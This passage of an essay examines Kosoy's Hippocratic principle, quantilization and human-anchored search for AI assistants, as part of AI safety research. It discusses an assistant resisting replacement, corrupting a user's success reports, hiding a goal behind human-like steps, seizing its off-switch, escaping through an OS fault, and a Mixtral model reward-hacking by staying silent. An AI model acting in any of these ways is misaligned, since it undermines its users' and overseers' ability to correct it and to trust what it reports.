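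Richens and colleagues applied the method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model of its effects that other researchers had fitted to trial data. The default was no drug. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that a reduced dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the average effect. These figures are statistical estimates, and nobody treated patients at the new doses.

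They also proved that an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, can't reliably prevent needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have had at least the same expected utility and caused less harm. Under mild conditions, for every such reward, some change in how outcomes come about will lead an assistant that maximises the reward to do needless harm, even if it is retrained on the same reward after the change. To satisfy a rule like Kosoy's, an assistant needs a model of what would have happened without it.

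Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions. They estimate how often an action leaves a patient worse off than a reference action would have, and subtract a penalty proportional to that rate. They also show that a suitable cap on the harm rate gives the same policy as the penalty.

They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over sixty months. The recorded treatments scored 3.345, with a harm rate of 0.383. A policy that ignored harm scored 6.063, with a harm rate of 0.268. The policy with the heaviest penalty for harm scored 5.095, with a harm rate of 0.065, assuming that a patient's responses to two treatments are uncorrelated. Its score was about 16% lower than that of the policy that ignored harm, but about 50% higher than that of the recorded treatments.

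Li and colleagues measured harm in this test against one fixed drug combination, whereas Kosoy would measure it against what the doctors did. Li and colleagues also define a version with a reference policy, which would be closer to Kosoy's measure. Their harm rate covers only the immediate outcome of each step, so a treatment that makes a patient worse this month and better next year counts as harmful.

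### When the baseline is an accident

The economist Tomasz Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, criticises utility functions that give more weight to a death the new treatment causes than to a death it fails to prevent. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) proposed utility functions of this kind in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*.

Strzalecki's example has an old drug that saves 10% of patients and a new one that saves 20%. If responses to the two drugs are independent, 18% of all patients would die on the old drug but live on the new one, and 8% would live on the old drug but die on the new one. Anyone who gives each of those losses more than 2.25 times the weight of a gain will keep prescribing the old drug, though it saves half as many people. Kosoy's principle also rules out the new drug if the patient's response is part of the universe,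 because the expected shortfall of 0.08 exceeds a bound of 0.01. If the response counts as luck, the new drug scores 0.2 against the old drug's 0.1, and the principle permits it.

Trials can't show what share of patients the switch would kill, because no patient gets both drugs in the same illness. The figure could be anything from 0% to 10%. Strzalecki points out that the decision therefore depends on a further assumption that the data don't supply. Li and colleagues had to assume a correlation for the same reason, and an assistant that followed Kosoy's formula would take the figure from its prior. Two assistants with the same trial results but different priors could therefore disagree about whether they may switch.

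Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, avoid the difficulty by giving each patient a probability of survival under each drug rather than a fixed outcome. The utility then depends only on those probabilities, which researchers can estimate from a trial, and it favors the new drug. Kosoy's formula works similarly when it averages over luck within a universe before taking the positive part.

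Strzalecki's main objection would remain even if we knew every patient's fate. If chemists had discovered the two drugs in the opposite order, the same decision-maker would have protected the other drug, so the choice of treatment depends on a historical accident. In Kosoy's setting, the choice can depend on the user's habits in the same way. If one doctor learned to prescribe the old drug and her colleague learned to prescribe the new one, a strict assistant could leave each of them with the drug she started with.

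Replacing the old drug with "no treatment" as the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Strzalecki notes, a patient sent home untreated may buy the old drug over the counter. Kosoy's baseline is clearer on this point because it is whatever would happen if the assistant left the task to the user, including any purchase of the old drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, argue that "first, do no harm" may in practice mean giving a due standard of care, which isn't the same as avoiding counterfactual harm. An assistant that does no worse than the careless doctor using it could fall short of that standard. But it would satisfy Kosoy's principle, which is named after the medical maxim but compares the assistant with its actual user.

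*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), by Strzalecki, Koch and Imai, sets out axioms under which such preferences are consistent. Strzalecki objects only that these preferences suit fewer situations than their supporters suppose.

### Accepting correction

Kosoy also connects the principle with corrigibility, which usually means that an AI doesn't resist its designers' attempts to modify it. The designers want this property because they may have made mistakes. Kosoy finds this paradoxical, because if they built the AI badly enough to give it the wrong goals, we have no obvious reason to think they got its corrigibility right. She answers that corrigibility makes sense only once we say which part of the design we can rely on. The Hippocratic principle relies on the assistant having sound, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's policy and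 preferences.

Kosoy argues that, given sound information, the assistant won't resist a beneficial change unless it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. A favourable average isn't enough. Suppose the user wants to replace the assistant with a new version. The assistant thinks that preventing this has a 95% chance of leaving the user better off by 0.5 and a 5% chance of leaving the user worse off by 0.5. On average, the user would gain 0.45. But the expected shortfall is 0.025, so resisting would violate a bound of 0.01.

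The argument holds only for an assistant that satisfies the inequality. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes doubts that we can rule out bad behaviour indirectly, by proving that an AI scores well and inferring that it must accept correction. He expects powerful systems to plan and act to improve their own understanding of the world. He thinks researchers would have to rule out resistance to correction and similar failures directly in such a system before they could prove any bound on its performance. An assistant with a badly mistaken prior could also be wrongly confident that resistance is harmless.

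Kosoy doesn't treat corrigibility as a substitute for safety. An AI can be willing to accept changes and still cause a catastrophe before anyone notices that it needs them.

A reader of her proposal saw a resemblance to non-obstruction, an idea from the alignment researcher Alex Turner. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people with that goal would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off. Kosoy agreed that the ideas were similar and described a Hippocratic AI as continuously non-obstructive for all the goals and beliefs that the user might plausibly have, given what the AI knows. "Continuously" means that we can compare leaving the AI on with switching it off at any moment, which corresponds to requiring the inequality to hold for every T.

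The match is closest when ε is zero. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are, so the assistant can't fall short in any universe to which it gives a positive probability. A positive ε is a weaker condition. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, it allows the assistant to ruin the user completely in universes that the assistant considers 1% likely in total.

### The principle alongside other designs

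Kosoy also suggested adding the principle to a separate plan for learning what users value. She first called this plan PreDCA. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she calls it "Physicalist Superimitation" and presents it as a hypothesised method. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. If some of these agents are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, it discards the hypothesis as a probable trick by whoever might be simulating the AI. It then infers the goals of the humans among the remaining agents and pursues some combination of those goals.

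An AI that wants what its users want can still fall into a trap out of ignorance, and Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle to protect against such mistakes. The danger remains hard to deal with by other means. In the 2023 agenda, she notes that once traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists. This is true even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

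She also names a weakness of the plan, which is that once the AI is confident it has identified its users, it defers to them only as far as the goals it has inferred require. The principle would offer limited help with this, because an AI that is sure of its users' goals sees few universes in which it could fall short of them.

Another of Kosoy's designs, dialogic reinforcement learning, doesn't use the inequality but has a similar starting point. The AI begins with a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it as it learns more. It learns partly by asking the user questions in a formal language, each with an explanation in ordinary words. The user can refuse to answer, change their mind or contradict themselves, and the AI points out contradictions and asks the user to resolve them. The AI aims to act as well as possible, judged by the user's knowledge,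 so the answers would also help close the gap between the user's beliefs and the AI's prior.

Kosoy considered a version of the collapse objection to this design. If the AI acts on the user's knowledge, the user's limited ability to calculate might prevent it from building better models of the world than the user can. Kosoy replied that a person's knowledge can refer to calculations the person can't do, such as the van driver's search for the shortest route, and that the AI may be able to do them.

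Kosoy has proposed a comparable rule for people who never chose to use an AI. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a running collection of short posts, she considers what a group that could build a superintelligent AI on its own should promise everyone else. She is most confident in the commitment that nobody should "predictably regret" having supported the project or having failed to oppose it. A commenter objected that this leaves room for threats, since a successful project could punish everyone who hadn't supported it. Kosoy agreed that the promise should exclude such threats.

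## Improving on the user in short steps: Hippocratic timeline-driven learning

An assistant that always delegates satisfies Kosoy's principle, but it achieves no more than its user would alone. To show that an assistant can satisfy the principle and still be useful, Kosoy outlined an algorithm called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The assistant takes over the task for a short time, tries to leave the user in a better position than she would have reached by then, and returns control to her. It then looks for another chance to do the same.

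For simplicity, Kosoy assumes a task that can only succeed or fail, such as building a defence against a malign AI. For a more ordinary example, suppose a user is moving her firm's customer records out of an old database whose format nobody documented. The supplier will shut the database down at the end of the month, so she either gets the records out intact by then or loses them.

### What the user reports

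Throughout the task, the user forecasts how likely she is to succeed or fail over different periods if she continues without further help. This forecast is the "timeline" in the algorithm's name. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines her filling in a chart at intervals. For the next hour, she might enter 0.01% for success, 0.01% for failure and 99.98% for still working, and she would also fill in entries for the next eight hours and the next month.

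At first the assistant often delegates to her, and by watching her it learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards. If she usually becomes more hopeful after testing a conversion script on a few records, but rarely thinks to do so, the assistant learns that she should test more often. In time it can predict better than she can how an action will affect her forecast.

The assistant should not simply take whatever action raises her forecast the most. Suppose she switched off the program that compares each copied record with the original. The error messages would stop, and she would soon report that she was almost sure to succeed, while damaged records piled up in the new database. An event like this, which makes her reports untrue, is called corruption. An assistant that maximised her reported chance of success would switch the program off as soon as it learned the effect.

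Kosoy's defence starts with the convention that corruption counts as failing the task. The user's forecast of failure in the next hour therefore includes the chance that she will be corrupted. If she correctly forecasts a 1% chance of failure, her own conduct leads to corruption at most 1% of the time.

One cycle of the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. The user reports her forecast.
2. The assistant considers the courses of action she might follow over the next hour, each with the probability that she would follow it.
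3. It predicts what chance of eventual success she would report at the end of each course, and ranks the courses accordingly.
4. It keeps the best-ranked fraction, φ, and picks one course from it at random, in proportion to her probabilities.
5. It carries out that course and returns control to her, and she reports again.

The third and fourth steps are quantilization. The hour is only an example, and Kosoy doesn't fix a length.

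### How much the risk can grow

If the user might spend the next hour in any of a thousand equally likely ways, ten of which lead to corruption, her own chance of corruption is 1%. The assistant ranks all thousand and keeps the best two hundred, so φ is one fifth. In the worst case, all ten corrupting ways are among the two hundred, and the assistant picks one of them 5% of the time.

In general, a course that the user would follow with probability *p* has a probability of at most *p*/φ once the assistant has dropped the rest. If we add this up over all the corrupting courses, we get Kosoy's bound:

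probability of corruption ≤ ε/φ

Here ε is the probability of corruption when the user acts alone, not the tolerated loss it stood for in the Hippocratic inequality. The bound holds however badly the assistant ranks the courses of action, even if it ranks every corrupting one at the top. It probably will rank them that way if corruption makes the user report that all is well.

A reader asked Kosoy whether the idea was for the assistant to keep more than twice as many courses as are likely to be corrupt. She agreed, but said the number should probably be much more than twice, since at exactly twice, half of the courses it keeps could still be corrupt.

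An assistant can get a similar effect without listing every course. It draws *n* courses at random from its model of the user's policy and follows the one it ranks highest. Byrnes describes the algorithm this way, with five draws. The chance that at least one of *n* draws is corrupt is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than *n*ε, so *n* plays the same role in the bound as 1/φ. If *n* is 1, the assistant follows the only course it draws, which is imitation.

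### Why the assistant hands back control so soon

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and the assistant has to estimate ε from the user's forecast. Suppose she expects a 1% chance of failure in the next hour but a 68% chance by the end of the month. For all the assistant knows, all of those failures could involve corruption. If it quantilized over the whole month and kept one fifth of her courses of action, the bound would be 0.68 / 0.2, or 340%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. If it quantilized over only the next hour and kept the same fraction, the bound would be 5%.

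Kosoy points out that this difficulty is common, because people mostly want an AI's help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. The assistant can discard every course that ends with the user reporting failure, but most of the remaining courses might still be failures that corruption has led her to report as successes.

On a typical hard task, the user expects to fail eventually but not soon. The assistant can therefore spend the next hour doing something she would have done only with luck, then let her carry on from there. Because little time has passed, she is probably still uncorrupted. If she reports a better chance of success, the improvement is therefore probably real.

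This reasoning fails if disaster could come at any moment. Kosoy assumes it can't, which in her example means that the malign AI isn't about to attack. If the user estimated her chance of failing in the next hour at 30%, an assistant that kept one fifth of her courses of action would again have no guarantee. It would have to choose a shorter interval, keep a larger fraction or delegate.

### Between imitation and the trap

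The customer records example can illustrate how many draws are worth making. In the next hour, the user has a 1% chance of switching off the checking program, a trap that leaves her no chance of success. She has a 10% chance of phoning the retired engineer who built the database, which raises her chance of eventual success to 50%. If she does anything else, her chance is 30%. Her chance of success on her own is therefore 0.01 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.3 = 0.317.

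Suppose the assistant wrongly ranks the trap first, the phone call second and everything else last. With five draws, it falls into the trap if the trap appears in any of them, which has probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. It makes the phone call if the call appears and the trap doesn't, which has probability 0.99⁵ − 0.89⁵, or 39.3%. In the remaining 55.8% of cases it does something else. The chance of eventual success is 0.393 × 0.5 + 0.558 × 0.3, or about 0.364.

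| Draws (*n*) | Trap | Phone call | Anything else | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.317 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.3% | 55.8% | 0.364 |
| 14 | 13.1% | 67.3% | 19.6% | 0.395 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 60.2% | 0.3% | 0.302 |

The assistant does best with 14 draws and beats the user with any number from 2 to 45. With 50 it does worse than she would, and as the number grows further, it falls into the trap almost every time.

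If the assistant had ranked the trap last, as it should have, it would have scored 0.382 with five draws and 0.499 with fifty. The wrong ranking therefore lowers its score by less than 0.02 with five draws but by almost 0.2 with fifty.

The assistant can improve on the user without knowing whether its ranking is right. It knows from the user's forecast that traps make up at most 1% of what she might do in the next hour. It can assume that the traps all rank first, calculate its score for each number of draws, and choose a number that still improves on hers. Kosoy relies on this kind of calculation when she says that the assistant can find settings that guarantee an improvement in expectation.

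If the assistant could rank everything the user might do and keep exactly the best fifth, it would score 0.385, slightly more than with five draws. The example also supports Kosoy's advice to keep much more than twice the corrupt share. An assistant that kept only the best 2% would choose the trap half the time and the phone call half the time, scoring 0.25. To do at least as well as the user, it has to keep about 2.7% or more.

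### One hour after another

When the assistant returns control, the user makes a new forecast. In the example with five draws, she reports a better chance of success about 44% of the time, either because of the phone call or because she no longer sees any errors. The improvement is real in 89% of those cases, but with fifty draws it would be real in only 60%.

If she still doesn't expect to fail in the next hour, the assistant can repeat the process. It will sometimes rely on a false report, but this does no further harm under Kosoy's convention, which counts a corrupted task as already failed. When the report is true, an hour under the assistant's control is at least as good as an hour under the user's. Handing over each successive hour therefore doesn't lower the overall chance of success. Kosoy describes the assistant as "gradually bending the user's trajectory towards success".

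A drawback of the convention is that it treats all failures as equally bad. After a failed migration, a user might prefer an assistant that stopped to one that trusted her false reports and went on to delete the backups of the firm's accounts.

Small improvements multiply over several steps. Suppose a task needs three good moves in a row, and the user makes each one 10% of the time. She makes all three once in a thousand attempts. An assistant that makes each good move 39.3% of the time, as in the example, makes all three in about 6% of attempts. If it instead drew five complete three-hour plans at the start and picked the best, it would make all three in at most 0.5% of attempts.

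A commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that repetition could multiply the probability of harmful plans in the same way. With five draws an hour, any given course can become up to five times as likely. Over ten hours, a particular sequence of courses could become almost ten million times as likely as under the user's policy. The commenter imagined an AI whose overriding goal was to turn off the stars, which people would find frightening. At every step, it could choose whichever of the things people might do anyway brought it slightly closer to that goal, without needing to do anything that looked like turning off a star.

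Kosoy replied that the assistant in her algorithm scores each step by the user's evaluation at the end of that step, rather than setting itself a distant goal and choosing steps to approach it. A sequence can gain probability at every step only if the user would evaluate the result favorably after each one. The commenter accepted this but added that it "puts a lot of weight on these estimates".

The reply works if she can notice within each interval that things are getting worse. It doesn't cover a series of changes that each look like progress to her but together lead to a bad outcome. The assistant would favour any such change that impressed her, even though it wouldn't be aiming for that outcome.

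### When the user's forecasts are wrong

The algorithm works only if the user estimates her own risk of failing soon fairly well. Suppose she reports a 1% chance of falling into the trap in the next hour when the real chance is 3%, and the phone call is as likely as before. Alone, she would succeed with probability 0.311. An assistant that trusted her forecast and made fourteen draws would succeed with probability 0.298, but with five draws the probability would be 0.330. The five-draw assistant would do better than her as long as her real risk was below about 4.4%, so a cautious assistant can tolerate some error in her forecasts.

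The user can also be too optimistic about the results of an action. Suppose the example has a commercial conversion tool instead of the phone call, and she has a 10% chance of buying it. An hour after buying it, she would report a 50% chance of success because the tool seems to work well. The real chance is 20%, because the tool mishandles rare records. She scores 0.287 on her own. With five draws, the assistant scores 0.246, because it buys the tool almost four times as often as she would.

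The bound on corruption doesn't prevent this, because nobody has manipulated her and nothing fails within the hour. She is mistaken about one option, and the assistant has sought it out. She is better off by her own beliefs, so the assistant has followed a rule based on them. An imitator would make her mistake only as often as she would.

A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that the scheme still requires people to have convenient properties, such as well-calibrated estimates of success, and took Kosoy to be removing such assumptions one at a time. Kosoy agreed and said that she starts with as many assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains.

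### When the assistant's model of the user is wrong

The figures above assume that the assistant draws from the user's actual policy, but it can only draw from its own model of that policy. Byrnes notes that the model will be somewhat inaccurate in practice, and that the proof needs only an upper limit on the inaccuracy. Let δ be the most by which the model can overstate the probability of any event. The probability of corruption under the model is then at most ε + δ, and the bound becomes (ε + δ)/φ. If ε and δ are both 1% and the assistant keeps one fifth of the courses, the risk of corruption is at most 10% instead of 5%.

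The user's forecast can't reveal δ, because she reports the risk of what she would actually do. She may know that she would never open a strange attachment. But an assistant that has never seen her receive one might assign a 10% chance to her opening it, and with five draws it could open the attachment 41% of the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of error in a method that developers use to train language models. The developers reward a model for good results but limit its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour departs from a base model that predicts people. Cohen and colleagues prove that even when a policy is very close to the base model, and the base model predicts a trusted person very well, the policy can do things that person would never do. A careful predictor gives some probability to actions it can't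 rule out, and a system trained to maximise reward can choose those actions. Their main theorem shows that in an unprecedented situation, such a system can switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward without departing much from the base model. More training data hardly helps. In an experiment, they trained the language model Mixtral to act as a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing back. The teacher used up much of its permitted divergence at the start, and staying silent after that added very little. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to that of the most heavily trained version about 89% of the time.

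Quantilization limits the damage differently, by capping how much more likely any single course of action can become. But it magnifies both the model's errors and the user's own risks, so the assistant needs to know how large those errors might be. Cohen and colleagues propose that a system should give each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible hypothesis about the trusted person, and ask for help whenever this leaves it without an action. Kosoy's 2019 delegative learner was similarly cautious. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the proposal for large language models.

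### A predictor good enough to be dangerous

Byrnes accepts that the system would be no more dangerous than the user working alone if the assistant accurately predicted what she would do and how she would later judge it. But he doubts anyone could build a good enough predictor without creating a dangerous system in the process.

Byrnes gives the example of a user who is writing a blog post about AI alignment and is about to type a new idea. He argues that to predict whether she will end up pleased with the idea, the assistant must already have thought of it and worked through its consequences. He thinks this requires trial and error with thoughts, in which the system learns from experience which lines of thinking are fruitful. For instance, a system that helps someone invent microscopes might suspect that lenses are connected to some branch of mathematics and decide to learn it.

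Byrnes expects that, by default, such a system would work out that controlling its off-switch would help it learn, and then find a way to take control. Quantilization wouldn't prevent this, because it limits only how the assistant uses the predictions, and the danger comes from the process that produces them.

Kosoy agreed that a capable system would have to learn how to think, but said this didn't invalidate her approach. She said she was trying to formalise such learning in her work on Turing reinforcement learning, where the AI can use an external computer. Byrnes had also claimed that her picture, in which an AI updates the probabilities of a list of hypotheses, left out the possibility that the system has the wrong goals. She replied that the problem appears in her picture as malign hypotheses on the list.

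Byrnes had doubts about indirect proofs of safety. Kosoy replied that in cryptography, a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack within the model's assumptions, without anyone having to list the attacks. She added that such proofs are hard to find and still rest on assumptions that nobody can prove.

The comparison shows that an indirect proof is possible in principle, but the quantilization bound assumes a limit on the errors in the assistant's predictions, which is what Byrnes doubts. A predictor with goals of its own might be accurate for months and then give a false prediction when this would benefit it most. Kosoy would need a separate guarantee about the predictor to rule that out. Byrnes says he has low confidence in the post and doesn't claim to have found a specific flaw in her argument.

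Byrnes also mentions an alternative in which an AI could copy how people come to understand the world, rather than what they do. He thinks this is possible but regards it as a very different research programme from Kosoy's.

The guarantee is also limited to what the assistant does through the shared keyboard. An AI might instead exploit a fault in the operating system and send messages over the internet. According to Byrnes, Kosoy has suggested that homomorphic encryption could in principle prevent this, because it lets a computer run a program on data that stays encrypted throughout. But it makes the computation extremely inefficient.

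### What sampling from the user rules out

A reader asked Kosoy whether the assistant would be badly limited if it could take only actions that the user might take. She answered that the restriction is obviously limiting, but that safety requires it.

Some users would lose the whole benefit. The doctor who always gives treatment A would gain nothing from her assistant's 90% accurate test, because every course the algorithm draws from her policy gives A, however many it draws. The algorithm therefore reduces to imitating her, even though the constraint doesn't require imitation when judged in advance.

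The assistant can depart further from the doctor who tosses a coin between two drugs, one of which is secretly toxic. Five draws include the safe drug at least once 97% of the time. If the assistant correctly predicts which drug will leave her more hopeful, it gives the safe one to about 97 patients in a hundred instead of fifty. If it predicts the opposite, it gives the toxic drug to about 97 in a hundred, and the bound doesn't prevent this because she already gives that drug half the time.

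The algorithm can therefore improve on a user only as far as her behaviour varies. Kosoy adds that it makes little difference whether an action is impossible for the user or just very unlikely. A user pressing keys at random could eventually type a working conversion program for her database, but this is so unlikely that the assistant would never draw that program.

Kosoy offered quantilization only to prove that some improvement is possible, and she thinks better strategies may exist. For example, an assistant that could assume its user was roughly rational might improve on the user more, because it could infer some of what the user wants from their choices and rely less on their reports. Kosoy hasn't given such an algorithm in the same detail, so it remains unclear how much an assistant could improve on its user.

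Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed about what to call such an assistant. One described quantilizing from a human policy as "human-imitating in a sense, but also superhuman". It would be at least modestly superhuman, depending on how hard it quantilized, and perhaps far faster than a person. The commenter also argued that an exact copy of your brain should count as aligned with you, and that a quantilized version of you is in much the same category.

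Another participant thought that quantilization was safe as long as it amounted to a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but that pushing it too hard would produce an unaligned intelligence that chose human-like behaviours because they served its purposes. The first participant was willing to say that we should become less confident in the system's alignment as it quantilizes harder.

Only an assistant that makes a single draw is strictly an imitator. With five draws, everything the assistant does in a given hour is still something the user might have done herself, so someone who watched for an hour couldn't tell the two apart. But across a hundred separate offices with the same database and the same kind of user, the assistants would phone the engineer about 39 times instead of ten, and would switch off the checking program about five times instead of once.

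## Chess moves that a human misjudges

An assistant guided by its user's ratings relies on her ability to tell a good position from a bad one. That ability is doubtful in chess, where the strongest programs win partly by making moves that many people would call mistakes.

A commenter on Kosoy's 2021 proposal raised the example of chess. The commenter thought the Hippocratic principle would let an assistant do better than people only by passing through states that people recognise as good, never through ones they find weird, frightening or impossible to judge. A chess engine under the same restriction would have to give up some of its best moves.

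The commenter then partly retracted this. They thought it quite possible to build an engine that plays only moves some group of people recognise as good, and that still beats everyone in the group. But those people might be wrong about why the moves are good, and would see sensible moves keep turning out better than they expected. Because computers are so much stronger than people, the commenter suspected that people would misjudge a large share of the moves that both rate highly in this way.

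Kosoy gave two replies. First, a user who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the possible continuations knows that it is good, even if she lacks the skill to see why. Second, an assistant using short-step quantilization would repeatedly reach positions that she rates as good but would need luck to reach alone, so over a whole game it would play much better than she does. Kosoy conceded that it would play worse than an unconstrained engine, and so might not be able to compete with an unaligned one, but thought it might be good enough.

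### Found, approved and rejected

Suppose a club player and an engine share one side of a chessboard, as the user and the assistant shared a keyboard. The engine's good moves fall into three groups. She would have played some of them herself, such as recapturing after she loses a piece. She would have missed others, such as a knight retreat that traps the enemy queen, but approves of them once she sees them. She rejects the rest even when she sees them, such as giving up a rook for an attack that wins fifteen moves later.

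| | Found and approved | Approved but not found | Good but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges the engine's whole policy in advance | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if she expects the engine to win at least as often as she would |
| She judges each move by her own reading of the board | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| She judges each move knowing that the engine chose it | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if she thinks the engine reliable enough |
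| Short-step quantilization | Within reach | Within reach, if she might have stumbled on it | Within reach only if she might play it anyway and likes the position when the step ends |

The commenter's objection applies to the second row of the table. In the first row, the player doesn't need an opinion about any particular move. If she expects to win one game in ten against a strong opponent and expects the engine to win nine, then by her own beliefs the engine's policy scores higher than hers, even though it includes rook sacrifices.

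The last row describes Kosoy's example algorithm, which is stricter than the principle it was meant to illustrate. The assistant draws its courses of action from what the player might do, and she seldom plays moves she thinks are bad, so the rook sacrifice will rarely come up. If it does, its rank depends on how she would rate the position at the end of the step. She will probably be pleased if the attack wins the rook back within three moves and the step lasts that long, but if it takes fifteen, she will see only that she has lost a rook.

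A move that turns out better than the player expected belongs in the middle column. For example, she may approve of a knight retreat because it defends a pawn, when the engine chose it because it traps the queen. The constraint doesn't take her reasons into account. This does no harm in chess, where she and the engine share the goal of winning. But an assistant with other aims could hide them by choosing actions that she would approve of for her own reasons, which is why the commenter went on from chess to the machine that turns off the stars.

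### Trusting a move because of where it came from

Kosoy's first reply moves the player from the second row of the table to the third. The worse the move looks, the better the engine has to be, and a worked example shows how much better.

Suppose the player's own quiet move wins 55% of the time. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the rook sacrifice is sound, in which case it always wins, and a 90% chance that it is unsound, in which case it wins 10% of the time. She therefore gives the sacrifice a 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% chance of winning, so the constraint forbids it. She then learns that the engine recommends the sacrifice, and she believes the engine judges such sacrifices correctly 99% of the time. The chance that the sacrifice is sound becomes 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%, which raises its chance of winning to about 93%, so the constraint now permits it.

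With these figures, the engine has to be right at least 90% of the time. If she had given the sacrifice only a 1% chance of being sound, the engine would have to be right 99% of the time. So the more she has to trust the engine over her own judgment, the better the record she should ask for.

The van driver can check a shorter route by adding up the distances, but a chess player often has no comparable way to check a move and has to rely on knowing where it came from. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) points out that a good move may have no short explanation, and that theorists believe the general problem of evaluating game trees lies outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

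Kosoy's reply assumes an exhaustive search, which would settle the matter, but no engine can search chess exhaustively from an ordinary middlegame position. A player does know that engines have beaten the best humans since 1997, which is strong evidence about chess. Such evidence is harder to get for a task that people want help with because nobody has done it before. A record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence about an assistant that might behave well only until a better opportunity arrives.

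### When the player has to carry on alone

A move that a human rejects may be good only for a player who can follow it up. If an engine sacrifices a club player's rook and then leaves her to finish the game, she will probably lose, so she was right to reject the move.

Hamade and colleagues studied this problem with teams of two chess programs, one strong and one weak. Before each of the team's moves, a fair coin flip determined which program would make it, and the two couldn't consult each other. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a network that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile on the chess website Lichess. The usual strong partner was a small version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The researchers compared Leela with strong partners they had designed to take the weak player into account.

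One of these, the "expector", looked two half-moves ahead, averaged over who might be moving, and chose the move that gave its team the best chance. Its team scored about 66% against Leela's team, although the expector scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. In the team games, its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance compared with 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Some of that difference arose because the expector made the game harder for Leela's partner, so not all of it came from helping its own.

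In a second format, the strong program named a type of piece and the weak one chose the move. The best partner in this format was Maia itself with some search added. It scored 60% against Leela when both played with weak partners, but only about half a percent when both played alone. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described doing something similar with weaker human partners, choosing moves he knows are second best because they suit the other player.

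Both formats used a program in place of a person. Because both involved chance, the strong partner couldn't predict exactly who would move next in the first format, or which move its partner would choose in the second. Still, they come closer than anything else in chess to an assistant that delegates. In Kosoy's algorithm the user forecasts her chances assuming she will continue by herself, so a brilliant position she would ruin correctly gets a low forecast. Part of the loss that seems to come from her poor judgement therefore comes from requiring that the assistant be able to hand the game back to her.

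### Search anchored to human play

Chess researchers have also built programs that look for better moves while staying close to the ones people choose. These programs start from a network that predicts human moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes one such network, Maia-2, as designed to match play at a given level, including the mistakes.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a search to the earlier Maia networks. The search plays out continuations in its head, 50 of them per move, and at each position it next examines the move with the largest value of

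Q(*a*) + *c* · τ(*a*) · √N / (n(*a*) + 1)

Here Q(*a*) is how well move *a* has turned out so far, τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would play it, N is the number of continuations tried from that position, and n(*a*) is the number that began with *a*. The constant *c* sets the strength of the anchor. If *c* is very large, the search tries moves in the same proportions as people play them, which is imitation, and if it is close to zero, the search tries the moves with the best results so far.

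Jacob and colleagues found a range of settings that made play both stronger and more like people's. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself, 54.3% with *c* at 2, and 52.4% with *c* at 0.5, where the anchor was too weak. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the bare network while predicting people's moves better than it did. Strength and likeness also improved together in Go, where the best setting raised the match with professional moves from 57.8% to 58.5%.

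Without search, the network played hundreds of rating points below the people it copied, because people at that level look ahead and it didn't. A perfect imitator would score the same as its user, but this one broke the no-worse-than-the-user constraint by a wide margin, and adding search recovered lost strength. Jacob and colleagues never played their chess programs against people, so the win rates show only that search improved on a poor copy of the players.

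They went on to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, in the version without messages. Their program considers up to thirty of the orders people would be likeliest to give, and maximises

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the program's policy, τ is the human one, and KL is the divergence between them. With λ at 0.1 it predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001 it followed people less closely, but it beat the same kind of search without an anchor both in score and in likeness to people. In games that mixed eight different programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, against 31.3% for an unanchored search and 7.9% for pure imitation.

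In Diplomacy, playing unlike humans is itself a disadvantage, because a player needs the others to cooperate. DORA, a program that learned without human data, predicted only 29.1% of human orders in Jacob and colleagues' tests. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with any program other than itself.

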